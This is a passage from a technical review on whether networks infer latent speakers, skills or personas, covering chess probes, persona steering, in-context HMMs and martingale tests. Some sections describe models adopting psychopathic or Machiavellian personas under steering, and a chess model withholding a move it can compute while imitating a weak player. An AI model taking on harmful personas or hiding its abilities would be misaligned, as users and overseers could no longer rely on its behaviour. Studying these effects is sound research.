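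To test whether the networks used the information, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games and took the difference. The networks then played Stockfish, a chess program, at its lowest level (about 1300 Elo), with this skill vector added to their activations or subtracted from them. The table gives win percentages over 5,000 games, where a draw counts as half a win:

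| | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Larger network, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| Smaller network, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Smaller network, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The losses are weaker evidence than the gains because many kinds of interference would make a network play worse, although Karvonen found that over 98% of moves remained legal. The large gains came after random openings. Karvonen argues that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so a network that predicts human moves should continue it weakly. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which is consistent with this explanation. But no human rating is correct for random moves, and the probe could assign only two labels.

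The intervention also had no exact expected result to check against, because nobody knows how much a given change in estimated skill should raise a win rate. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, knew what the new prediction should be when they set the source weights in their networks. Karvonen's result shows that the direction affects the quality of play, but not that the network uses it as a graded belief.

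Playing strength is an unreliable guide to the skill a network has inferred. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained similar networks, again without giving them ratings, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks trained on the 1000 and 1300 groups reached about 1500 when they nearly always chose the most probable move. If three players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make different mistakes, the best move has an average probability of 0.4 and no mistake has more than 0.2. Always choosing the most probable move is then better than playing like any of the three. This average weights the players equally, so the improvement requires no inference about who is playing.

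### Identifying individual players

Later chess studies used labels for individuals. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, made ten copies of Karvonen's larger network and fine-tuned each on the moves of one grandmaster. On a grandmaster's unseen games, the copy trained on that player predicted the move correctly only about 1.7 percentage points more often, on average, than the other copies. Yet ranking the players by likelihood put the right one first in nine cases out of ten, because the weak evidence from each move accumulates.

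In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) fitted a short vector to each of 47,864 players. Given 100 games by one player, their method identified that player 94.4% of the time. It picks the player with the closest vector, so it ranks the players but doesn't give probabilities whose calibration could be tested.

Frisoni and colleagues also joined five of their copies into one network, with a router that reweights the copies for each prediction. The router did not receive the players' names. It put at least half of its weight on two copies in 99.9% of cases, compared with about 20% when the copies had trained on random mixtures of players. Although these weights resemble a posterior over players, their high concentration is not evidence that the router has identified the player. The router learned the weights to predict moves well, and could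 weight one grandmaster's copy most heavily in the opening and another's in the endgame of the same game.

### Truthful and untruthful agents

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network groups its sources into personas. They proposed that language models can separate truth from falsehood because truthful writers share other features, and tested part of this idea with simulated agents that do arithmetic.

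Each training example names an agent and gives an equation. Every operator has a true meaning and a false one. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 or 1. Truthful agents use the true meaning 80% to 100% of the time and untruthful agents 0% to 20% of the time.

In one experiment, a four-layer transformer saw three agents use all four operators and four other agents use only three of them. The test was how it would complete equations in which those four agents used the remaining operator. Joshi and colleagues compared two versions of the training data:

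- **With personas.** Two of the three fully observed agents were truthful on every operator, and the third was untruthful on every operator.
- **Without personas.** Each of the three was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between them.

With personas, the network predicted that an agent that had been truthful on three operators would be truthful on the fourth, and that an untruthful agent would remain untruthful. Without personas, its predictions showed no clear pattern, and it predicted that the most truthful agent would give the false answer. This was reasonable because the most similar agent in the training data used the false meaning of that operator.

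The experiment supports the claim that networks can extend a trait to new situations when the training data contain groups of similar sources. It provides little evidence about inferring a speaker from text, because every example starts with a token naming the agent, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared the two versions only with each other, although they could have compared them with the exact predictions of an observer who knew about the two groups. For a clearly truthful agent, that observer would give the true answer a probability of about 0.9, the middle of the 80% to 100% range.

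Joshi and colleagues then fitted probes to the last layer just before the answer. The probes recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the agent. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right at most 48% of the time. The network seems to compute both answers and then select one based on the agent.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Maia-2, a transformer that receives a chess player's rating and predicts that player's moves. The study used positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and chooses the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across ratings. In the lowest rating band, the model chose the best move 14.4% of the time,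 but retraining only its final layer raised this to 82.8%. Most of the improvement remained when that layer was trained only on activations from the highest rating, so the information needed for a better move was present even when the model imitated a weak player.

Maia-2 and several other chess models don't need to infer skill because they receive the players' ratings as input. The model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) receives both ratings before the first move. Maia-3, which *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines, represents a rating as a point on a straight line between a "weak" vector and a "strong" one. The midpoint represents a middling player, unlike the midpoint between two task vectors, which represents uncertainty about which source is active.

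### Persona mixture models

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) apply the persona formula to conversation. Their hidden variable is the speaker's state, which the training data do not label. It includes emotions, beliefs and goals as well as lasting traits. They call a model that averages over such states a "persona mixture model" and argue that existing pretrained models come close to this ideal.

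One study compared seven pretrained models with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote eight possible versions of a person's next turn in conversations from five collections. The pretrained models predicted human text about as well as their own, while the instruction-tuned models predicted their own text much better. The pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the three collections tested with MAUVE, which measures how closely two sets of text match and has a maximum of 1. Their replies were also more varied than those of the instruction-tuned models.

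These results are good evidence that pretrained models imitate people in general better than assistants do. But a model could do well on both measures without inferring who is speaking. In the earlier example, two equally likely personas write a certain token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model of the average writer always gives that token a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.69 nats on both human text and its own, and it writes the token as often as people do. Knowing the speaker would reduce the loss to 0.33 nats, but neither measure would show this improvement.

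Reddit comments, one of the five collections, carry usernames, which would allow a more direct test. One could measure how much better a model predicts a user's next comment when given that user's earlier comments rather than another user's comments on the same topic. This would show whether the model uses evidence about the speaker. Measuring its calibration could then test whether it gives that evidence the right weight.

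### A persona added during pretraining

Minder and colleagues created a persona and added it to ordinary web text. A larger language model, following a written set of values, wrote first-person reflections on about 10% of the training documents. The reflections average 53 tokens, and each follows a special marker that signals the change of speaker. Minder and colleagues trained networks with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters on these data, then fine-tuned them on 300,000 conversations in which an assistant replies in the same persona.

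They measured whether the finished assistants followed the written values, resisted jailbreaks and avoided risky choices in moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the larger network did about 19 percentage points better when the reflections appeared throughout pretraining than when they appeared only at the end, and the smaller network did about 4 points better.

One experiment tested whether the assistant had taken on the persona from pretraining. The researchers removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article of the written values, then counted how often the assistant still cited it. Averaged over five articles, the network trained on reflections throughout pretraining cited the article at 21% of its usual rate, while a network without reflections in pretraining never cited it. Some of what the persona said in pretraining therefore carried over to the assistant.

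The marker identifies the speaker, so the network can predict a reflection without inferring who is writing. The researchers also excluded the marker from the training loss, so the network never learned to predict when the persona would speak.

Another result is closer to inference from text. Minder and colleagues varied whether the fine-tuning replies matched the persona's way of writing and whether they came after the same marker as in pretraining. The improvement on the dilemmas depended on the replies matching the persona's writing, and the marker made little difference. The content and style of the text seem to have linked the assistant to the persona more than the marker did. But this link formed as fine-tuning changed the parameters, so it is not evidence that the network updates a posterior over speakers within a single context.

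The researchers could test that with the same corpus. They know where every reflection begins and ends, so they could remove the markers from reflections that the network has not seen. If the network infers the speaker, its predictions should shift towards the persona as a reflection continues. To check the size of the shift, they could estimate the network's implied probability that the persona is speaking and compare it with the known boundaries.

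## Belief and persona readings in pretrained language models

Researchers who study an existing language model can choose its prompt but not the sources of its training text. Some prompt it with a sequence from an HMM whose rules they know. Others prompt it with statements by a known persona, or search its activations for the kind of triangle that beliefs formed in small transformers. None of them can calculate the posterior that the model's own training text implies.

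### HMM sequences in the prompt

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave openly available language models from the Qwen and Llama families sequences from 234 HMMs with between 2 and 64 hidden states. The prompt contained only the emitted symbols, up to 2,048 of them, so a model had to infer the rules from the sequence itself.

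For many of the HMMs, the models' accuracy approached that of a benchmark that used the true rules. They did best when the HMM was fairly predictable and "mixed" quickly, meaning that the influence of its earlier states soon faded. Dai and colleagues measured mixing by the factor that multiplies this influence at each step. For Mess3, that factor is the $\zeta$ of the constrained belief. The influence halves in one step at a factor of 0.5 and in about 69 steps at 0.99, the slowest mixing they tried. When mixing was slow and the symbols were noisy, the models learned slowly or never matched the benchmark.

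The benchmark was the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely path through the hidden states. A prediction based on one path can be worse than one that averages over all the states, although Dai and colleagues call the algorithm's accuracy the theoretical optimum. Suppose the process is in state A with probability 0.4 and in B or C with probability 0.3 each. If A always emits a 0 and the other two always emit a 1, predicting from the most likely state gives a 0, although a 1 has probability 0.6. The models' full predicted distributions are therefore more informative than the comparison with Viterbi, and in the examples they show, these also moved towards the true distributions.

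They also gave a language model more than 1,000 past trials of a mouse choosing between left and right, and it predicted the next choice correctly 86.2% of the time. An HMM that neuroscientists had designed for the task, with hidden states for the mouse's strategies, was correct 82.2% of the time. The language model may have inferred the strategies, but it could also have found other regularities that the HMM leaves out.

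*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* used the exact belief update instead of Viterbi and examined the models' internal activations. For a three-state HMM, a linear probe on Qwen-3-1.7B recovered the exact belief almost perfectly from the second layer onward, and the probe's outputs formed a noisy version of the expected fractal. However, *Markovian Circuit Tracing* showed with untrained networks that a linear map can recover much of such a belief from the last few tokens alone.

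The interventions are better evidence. The researchers ran the model on one sequence and changed its activation at the last position to match the belief from another sequence. In the strictest version, they made the smallest change that would produce the new probe reading. Emneby and colleagues had found that such changes in the Mess3 transformer can fall along directions the network doesn't use. Here the probe used only the few directions in which the activations varied most, which guards against that problem. The model's predictions did shift towards those implied by the new belief.

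In a slow-mixing HMM, the probe worked well in the first three layers, but the intervention failed there, even when the researchers replaced the whole activation. The early belief may still have been useful, because later layers can rebuild the original belief from earlier positions, which the intervention left unchanged.

A smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, also had a readable belief, but replacing its entire activation never produced the expected predictions. The paper presents this as information that the model holds but doesn't use. But OLMo also predicted these sequences poorly. Replacing the whole activation at the last layer gives the model's own prediction for the other sequence, so a failure there means only that this prediction was wrong.

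To find out which algorithm the models use, the study also compared 12 models with several standard methods on 75 HMMs, and none matched the models in every case. In Qwen, the most effective intervention altered the output of a "soft n-gram" predictor, which learns from the prompt how much weight to give each of the last few symbols. Altering a simpler statistic, the frequencies of symbol pairs, had almost no effect in the slow-mixing HMM, although a probe could read that statistic easily. The paper concludes that the models approximate the belief from a short window of recent symbols rather than carrying out the exact update. This fits their trouble with slow mixing, where older symbols still matter.

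Inferring a persona would mean weighing sources the model had already learned, but these experiments test whether it can estimate a new one. The model has not seen the HMM in the prompt before, just as the transformers trained on many sources had not seen the new dice they were given. The exact update is also an unfair standard for a model that starts without the HMM's rules, since even a perfect Bayesian learner would need to see many symbols to match it.

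### The martingale test

Another way to test a model without knowing its prior is to check whether its predictions are consistent with each other. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a condition called the martingale property. After observing $z_1, \dots, z_n$, a model should satisfy

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

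for every $k$. In words, its prediction for the next observation should equal its prediction for any later one, averaged over everything it might generate in between.

The two-coin mixture satisfies this condition. After two heads, the exact predictor gives heads a probability of 0.716. If it then generates a flip and updates on the result, its next prediction is 0.741 after heads and 0.652 after tails. The average is 0.716 × 0.741 + 0.284 × 0.652, which is still 0.716. A flip that the predictor generates itself adds no information about the coin, so the prediction shouldn't change on average.

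Any Bayesian predictor has this property if it treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial tasks with exchangeable data. The models roughly satisfied the property over short continuations but drifted from it over longer ones in some settings. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as it would in a Bayesian reference model. Falck and colleagues concluded that the experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

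That conclusion is too broad for the question of latent inference, because many exact Bayesian predictors fail the test. For example, an observer who is certain that the zero-one-random process has reached its random step predicts a 1 with probability ½ for the next token, but a 0 with certainty for the one after it. The two predictions differ because the order of the tokens matters in this process. A language model has learned from text, where order nearly always matters, so it may not treat a list of coin flips as exchangeable either. People who make up "random" flips, for instance, tend to avoid long runs. The drift shows only that these models did not reason like a statistician who knows that the flips are independent.

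Later work is divided. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) agreed with Falck and colleagues, finding no consistent evidence that language models make coherent Bayesian predictions. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, replied that sensitivity to order is a matter of degree. They measured it by the excess loss relative to a Bayesian predictor, the same quantity used earlier, summed over positions. By this measure, the transformers they studied were closer to a Bayesian predictor than to one that uses only observed frequencies. They traced the sensitivity to the way transformers encode position.

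In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by asking Llama-3.1-8B the same question repeatedly within one context. Its average answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five answers sampled separately from the same model removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. A model that had begun to copy its own earlier answers could also look stable.

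A related test would suit persona inference better, because it works even when order matters. If a model's text really comes from a mixture of personas, the correct weight on each persona stays the same on average as the model writes. In the coin example, the weight on the 0.8 coin is 0.719 after two heads. After one more generated flip it becomes 0.804 or 0.506, which again averages 0.719. So if someone reads persona weights from a model's activations, they can let the model continue the text many times and check whether the average weight moves. A steady drift would show that the numbers are not the posterior weights behind the model's own text, and nobody needs to know the true posterior to detect it. (Passing would prove much less, since a number that never changes would pass too.)

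### Persona statements as evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a model adopts a persona. Each prompt contained $N$ questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each with the yes-or-no answer a particular persona would give, followed by a new question. They recorded the probability the model assigned to the answer that fits the persona. The five main personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism, all of which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally avoids.

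They combined this with steering. At one layer they added a vector to the activations, calculated as the difference between the average activations for answers that fit the persona and answers that don't. They then fitted one formula to both effects:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$ is how far one unit of steering shifts the log-odds. The constant $b$ is the log-odds before any examples or steering, and serves as the prior. The last term is the evidence from the examples. Its size is set by $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it is discounted as examples accumulate.

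The formula fitted well. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It can also be solved for the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

These predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Overall correlations were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. For traits the models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

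If the examples were independent evidence, $\alpha$ would be zero and the log-odds would grow in proportion to $N$, as they do for a run of heads. Bigelow and colleagues instead assumed slower growth, because earlier studies had found that a model's loss on successive examples falls as a power of their number. The difference is large. With $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and no steering, for example, the formula gives these probabilities for the persona:

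| Examples | Independent evidence ($\alpha = 0$) | Discounted evidence ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 16 | above 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 64 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

A discount could be correct Bayesian reasoning, because twenty statements about manipulating people largely repeat each other, so the twentieth should count for less than the first. But the model might also discount evidence that it should count in full. The formula describes how fast the model changes its behaviour. Judging whether that rate is correct would require the probability of each answer under each persona, which the experiment doesn't provide.

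The prior has a similar problem. Bigelow and colleagues fitted $b$ to the model's behaviour instead of measuring it from the training text, so we can't tell from it whether the model gives each persona the right starting weight. They interpret steering as a change to the prior, but the formula adds $a\,m$ and $b$ to the evidence term, so a fixed amount of extra evidence would have the same effect. The formula also equates the probability of the persona with the probability of its answer. If a persona gives the fitting answer only 90% of the time, a model certain of that persona should give the answer a probability of 0.9.

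They fitted the formula to averages over many contexts and note that it describes these averages better than the raw data. As with the two coins, an average can hide whether a model follows the evidence in each context. The correlation of 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it seems, since any flexible S-shaped curve that rises at about the right place would correlate highly.

The crossover predictions are the most useful part because they show that steering and examples trade off in a regular way. When steering was too strong, this pattern no longer held and answers moved towards 50/50, even after many examples of the persona. Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

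### Reading three personas from activations

Bigelow and colleagues inferred the belief from the model's answers. Yan and colleagues used the same persona statements but read the belief from activations, as they had done for their own small transformers. They chose psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness, the three most clearly separated of the five personas they had measured. Each prompt listed $N$ statements by one persona and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They recorded the activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of that line.

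For each persona, they averaged the activations from three prompts of 128 statements to get a persona vector. They then took prompts with different statements, subtracted the average activation across the three personas at the same $N$, and expressed what was left as a weighted combination of the persona vectors. These are the results for prompts of psychopathic statements at the sixth layer:

| Statements | Psychopathy | Interest in science | Agreeableness | $R^2$ |
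|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

The method fixes in advance much of the pattern in the first three columns of numbers, which looks like a belief moving from ignorance to near certainty. The coefficients must add up to one, so when one rises the others must fall on average. With no statements, the three prompts are identical and nothing remains after the subtraction, so every coefficient is exactly ⅓ whatever the model believes. The result at 128 statements is nearly fixed too, because the persona vectors come from prompts of that length. A new prompt of the same length and persona should land close to its own vector as long as the activations are reproducible.

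The fit also returns coefficients even when the persona vectors explain almost nothing. After four statements, psychopathy has a coefficient of 0.50, but the three vectors account for only 5% of the variation in the activations. The coefficients can also be negative, and the −0.02 in the last row can't be a probability.

The method does not determine how the coefficients change between the two ends, and they change slowly. After one statement, the coefficient for psychopathy is 1.3 times the average of the other two. If later statements were independent and equally strong evidence, the ratio would be about 3 after four statements and about 100 after sixteen, but in the table it is 2 and 3. This slow growth resembles the discounted evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. It could also mean that the coefficients measure something other than a posterior, such as how much persona-related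 text the model has read. The values come from only three sequences, so small differences between them mean little.

In another test, Yan and colleagues wrote prompts of 32 statements that mixed psychopathy with interest in science, and found that the psychopathy coefficient rose almost in a straight line with the share of psychopathic statements. They take this as evidence that the coefficients are graded. But a posterior over which one of these personas is speaking should not rise in a straight line, because it should be close to 0 or 1 except when the two kinds of statement are nearly balanced. For example, in a prompt with 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones, the psychopathic statements outnumber the others by 16. Even if each of those 16 favours psychopathy by a factor of only 1.3, the odds are more than 60 to 1.

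A straight line is what one would expect if the activation holds an average of the statements, which estimates the mixture's proportions. It might also reflect a belief about a single speaker who has both traits. (The reported correlation of 0.985 doesn't settle the shape by itself, because a posterior that jumped from about 0.01 to 0.99 would have a correlation of about 0.97 at the proportions tested.)

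Yan and colleagues repeated the analysis on the question-and-answer format with five personas. The coefficient for the correct persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7, and its correlation with the log-odds of the model's answers was 0.92. This is only weak evidence of a link between the activations and behaviour, since any two quantities that rise with the number of examples will be correlated.

They call the persona result qualitative evidence because there is no true posterior to compare it with. They steered their small transformers along the task vectors but did not steer the model along the persona vectors. Steering could show whether the coefficients affect the next statement, but not whether they affect it by the right amount. The same limit applies to Karvonen's skill vector.

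The method gives clearer results for simple word tasks, such as translating English into French or giving a word's opposite. Across 12 pretrained models, the largest of five coefficients matched the right task no more often than chance after one example, but at least 97% of the time after four. Few other tasks would produce a pair such as "cat: chat", whereas many kinds of people could say "I have what it takes to get to the top."

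### Searching for beliefs without labels

Both persona studies depend on the researchers already knowing which personas to look for. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for beliefs without specifying them in advance. The search began with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The set for Gemma's layer 20 has 16,384 directions, called latents.

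Levinson grouped latents whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. For each group, a second network fitted a small number of extreme points and expressed every activation as a weighted average of them. If the extreme points stand for hidden states, the weights could be a belief over those states. Levinson kept 13 groups that appeared to have at least three extreme points, since two would give a line, which is hard to tell from an ordinary feature.

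To check the method, Levinson ran it on a small transformer trained on a mixture of five processes, the same kind of mixture that Shai and colleagues had used to study separate beliefs. The method found a group of latents for each process. On held-out data, those groups predicted the correct beliefs with an average $R^2$ of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. This partial success came from the best of many settings, which Levinson could identify only because the correct beliefs were known. They are not known for Gemma, so its settings cannot be chosen this way.

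Activations can form a triangle even when they don't represent a belief. Suppose one latent is active in first-person text, another in second-person text and a third in third-person text. Together their activations can fill out a triangle because each covers a different part of it. If the model never uses the weights as a mixture, the triangle reflects only three separate features, which Levinson calls a tiling artefact.

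The main test for tiling compares two predictions of the probability that Gemma gives to a token, one from the weights on all the extreme points and one from the single most informative latent in the group. If the triangle is just tiling, the best latent should predict as well as the weights. Levinson made this comparison for 50 tokens, separately for activations near a corner and in the interior, where a belief would be divided.

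Three of the 13 groups passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two groups passed both tests, so five passed at least one. For comparison, Levinson formed groups of latents at random, but only three of these looked enough like triangles to test. The results table shows all three failing in the interior, with the weights winning for none of the 50 tokens, and the abstract and main text also report no passes among the random groups. The table's caption reports that one passed in the interior, but this is probably a mistake.

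Five of 13 real groups passing, against none of three random groups, is still weak evidence. If random groups passed at the same rate as real ones, all three would fail about 23% of the time. The very small $p$-values for individual groups don't help much, because the 50 tokens come from the same passages and so are not independent tests.

The comparison also favours the weights, because with three extreme points they contain two independent numbers, while a latent is only one. Two unrelated features could together predict better than either alone without representing a probability distribution. Levinson raises a similar possibility for the group with the strongest result, whose 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions. A fairer test would compare the weights with the best pair of latents.

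Steering also supported one of the five groups, which has six latents and whose corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. This group scored 0.42, the highest of any group, although one of the random groups reached 0.36. Levinson could not test the other four this way because they had no corner descriptions clear enough to judge.

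Even this group is a doubtful case of a graded belief. Its weights predicted better than the best latent near the corners but much worse in the interior, where they had almost no predictive value. Its second-person corner was hard to recognise in unaltered text and accounted for more than three-quarters of the corner examples, so it may be a default state. The remaining contrast, between first-person and third-person writing, affects what Gemma writes next, but an ordinary feature could also produce that effect.

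## Where synthetic sources and personas differ

The exact posterior in a known mixture depends on the experimenter's decisions. The experimenter lists the sources, generates each sequence from one of them, usually keeps the sources few and distinct, and trains the network until it predicts the mixture nearly as well as possible. Nobody made these decisions for ordinary text, so the persona posterior may be poorly defined even for a language model that predicts text very well.

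### Two populations with the same short sequences

In one hypothetical population of coins, half land heads 20% of the time and half land heads 80% of the time. In a second, 18% never land heads, 64% are fair and 18% always land heads. For each sequence, someone picks a coin at random and keeps flipping it.

Both populations give every sequence of up to three flips exactly the same probability. Three heads, for example, have probability ½ × 0.2³ + ½ × 0.8³ = 0.26 in the first population and 0.64 × 0.5³ + 0.18 = 0.26 in the second. But the posteriors differ:

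| Flips so far | First population: weight on the 0.8 coin | Second population: weight on the always-heads coin | Probability of heads next (first / second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| H, H | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| H, H, H | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.79 / 0.85 |

After three heads, an observer of the first population is 98% sure that the 0.8 coin is active. An observer of the second assigns 69% probability to the always-heads coin and 31% to the fair coin. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and their predictions first differ on the fourth flip.

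A network trained on three-flip sequences would receive the same data from either population, so nothing about the network could show which one the experimenter had used. Both posteriors depend only on the flips, so probes could accurately recover both from the same network. A researcher who assumed the first list of coins would report near-certainty, and one who assumed the second would report considerable doubt. Good predictions don't determine the set of sources or personas.

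A fourth flip separates the populations, but only slightly. A network that predicted sequences from the first population as if they came from the second would have an excess loss of 0.037 nats on that flip and none on the first three.

### What longer contexts can settle

One could reply that language models see far more than three tokens. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that $2m-1$ observations per sequence are enough to distinguish a mixture of $m$ sources from every other mixture of $m$ or fewer, and that $2m-2$ are sometimes too few. For two coins, the threshold is three flips. Two flips can't distinguish the first population from a mixture of a 0.9 coin with weight 0.36 and a 0.275 coin with weight 0.64.

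Ruling out mixtures with more sources takes one more observation. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, explain that $2m$ observations leave only one possible mixture, however many sources the alternatives have. This is why the three-coin population can match the two-coin one for three flips but not for four.

Words are much more informative than coin flips. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher show that if no source in any group of $k$ is a weighted combination of the others in that group, $m$ sources need only $(2m-1)/(k-1)$ observations per document, rounded up. If 1,000 sources each have their own random distribution over 50 types of word, $k$ is 50 and 41 words per document are enough. With at least 1,000 types, three words are enough. If these results applied to people's writing, ordinary documents would easily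 be long enough.

The theorems assume that the researcher knows the exact probability of every sequence and that a source's observations are independent of each other. Neither assumption holds for text. If a source's observations can depend on earlier ones, there is also more than one way to divide a population into sources. "Pick a coin at random, then keep flipping it" is a process with hidden states, so one could count the whole first population as a single source. Likewise, one could describe the chemist and the conspiracy theorist as a single author whose opinions the reader doesn't know yet.

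Ergodic theory provides a rule for splitting such sources. A process is stationary if the probability of any string doesn't depend on its position. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, states the standard theorem that every stationary process can be written as a mixture of stationary ergodic processes in exactly one way. For the coins, the ergodic parts are the individual coins, so they can't be merged under this rule, and the two populations have different parts.

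This is the best answer to the two-population example, but the ergodic parts of text need not be personas. They correspond to whatever stays constant through an endless sequence. Dębowski's illustration is a book's topic, which a reader can recognise from how often words such as "bijection" or "fossil" appear. Someone who wrote one book on mathematics and another on palaeontology would contribute to two parts, and two people with identical habits would contribute to the same one. Minder and colleagues instead define a persona by what persists across a speaker's documents.

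Real documents are also finite and not stationary. A letter, for example, opens with a greeting and closes with a signature. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher point out that even when order carries no information, a finite sequence need not be a mixture of i.i.d. sources. If one red card and one black card are shuffled and dealt, both orders are equally likely, but the cards always differ in color, which no mixture of i.i.d. sources can guarantee.

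### Recovering the list that a network uses

Researchers could test an assumed list of sources by having the network generate long sequences. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* uses predictive Monte Carlo, in which a trained network continues a sequence many times and researchers estimate the source from each completed sequence. These estimates give the network's implicit prior when the context starts empty, and its implicit posterior when it starts with a prompt. For networks trained on long sequences from the two populations above, the estimated shares of heads should be near 0.2 and 0.8 for one network, and near 0, 0.5 and 1 for the other.

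In the paper's simplest test, a network trained on coins of every possible bias was given a prompt of 32 flips, only five of them 1s. The recovered posterior closely matched the exact one. In another task, similar to rolling dice, the recovered posterior showed networks moving from choosing among known sources to estimating new ones. Comparing predictions did not reveal this change at the prompt length used.

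The method gave less clear results on unfamiliar data. For a regression network trained on eight sources, the recovered posterior matched the exact one on a familiar prompt, but on a prompt from a new source it didn't match the posterior expected from either choosing or estimating. The researchers don't know whether the network behaved in a third way or its generated sequences violated the conditions that the method requires. Checks of these conditions on another transformer have been inconclusive.

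It is also unknown whether the method works for language models. Researchers can estimate a coin's bias from a long run of flips, but they would have to decide which features of a long text define its persona. As an intermediate step, the paper proposes training a small transformer on a known mixture of behavioural personas and tracking its posterior before, during and after exposure to examples of bad behaviour.

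### Speakers who change partway

In the synthetic mixtures, one source generates the whole sequence. People quote each other, take turns in a conversation and change their tone. Even a small chance of switching limits how certain an observer should be about who comes next. Suppose there are two sources and a 5% chance of switching between one token and the next. If $w$ is the weight on the first source after the latest token, the weight for the next token is

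$$0.95\,w + 0.05\,(1-w) = 0.05 + 0.9\,w$$

which is never above 0.95. An observer who knows exactly who produced the last word should still give a 5% chance that someone else will produce the next.

Switching also makes older evidence count for less. Suppose the two coins land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. After twenty heads in a row, the probability that the next flip uses the 0.8 coin is about 0.93. Two tails then reduce it to 0.44. If the source couldn't switch, the odds after the same 22 flips would still be about 69 billion to one in favour of the 0.8 coin.

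The Bayesian picture can accommodate switching, because the experimenter can build it into the HMM and calculate the posterior as before. The harder problem is that switches in text follow rules. When a quotation ends, the earlier speaker returns with the same opinions. An observer that assumed a constant switching rate would forget the narrator during a long quotation.

Several personas can also matter at once. *The persona selection model* gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. Predicting the next sentence requires modeling Linda, David and the story's implied author. A single set of probabilities over the three could describe who is speaking, but there must also be a separate distribution over what David might be like, and it should persist while Linda talks.

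A test with quotations could show whether a model separates these beliefs. A researcher would insert the same angry paragraph into two copies of a calm article, as a quotation in one and in the journalist's own voice in the other, and compare the model's predictions for the text that follows. If the model treats the whole article as one source, the paragraph should be equally strong evidence about the journalist in both copies. Minder and colleagues' corpus could support a similar test, because its reflections interrupt documents at random points and the original text then resumes.

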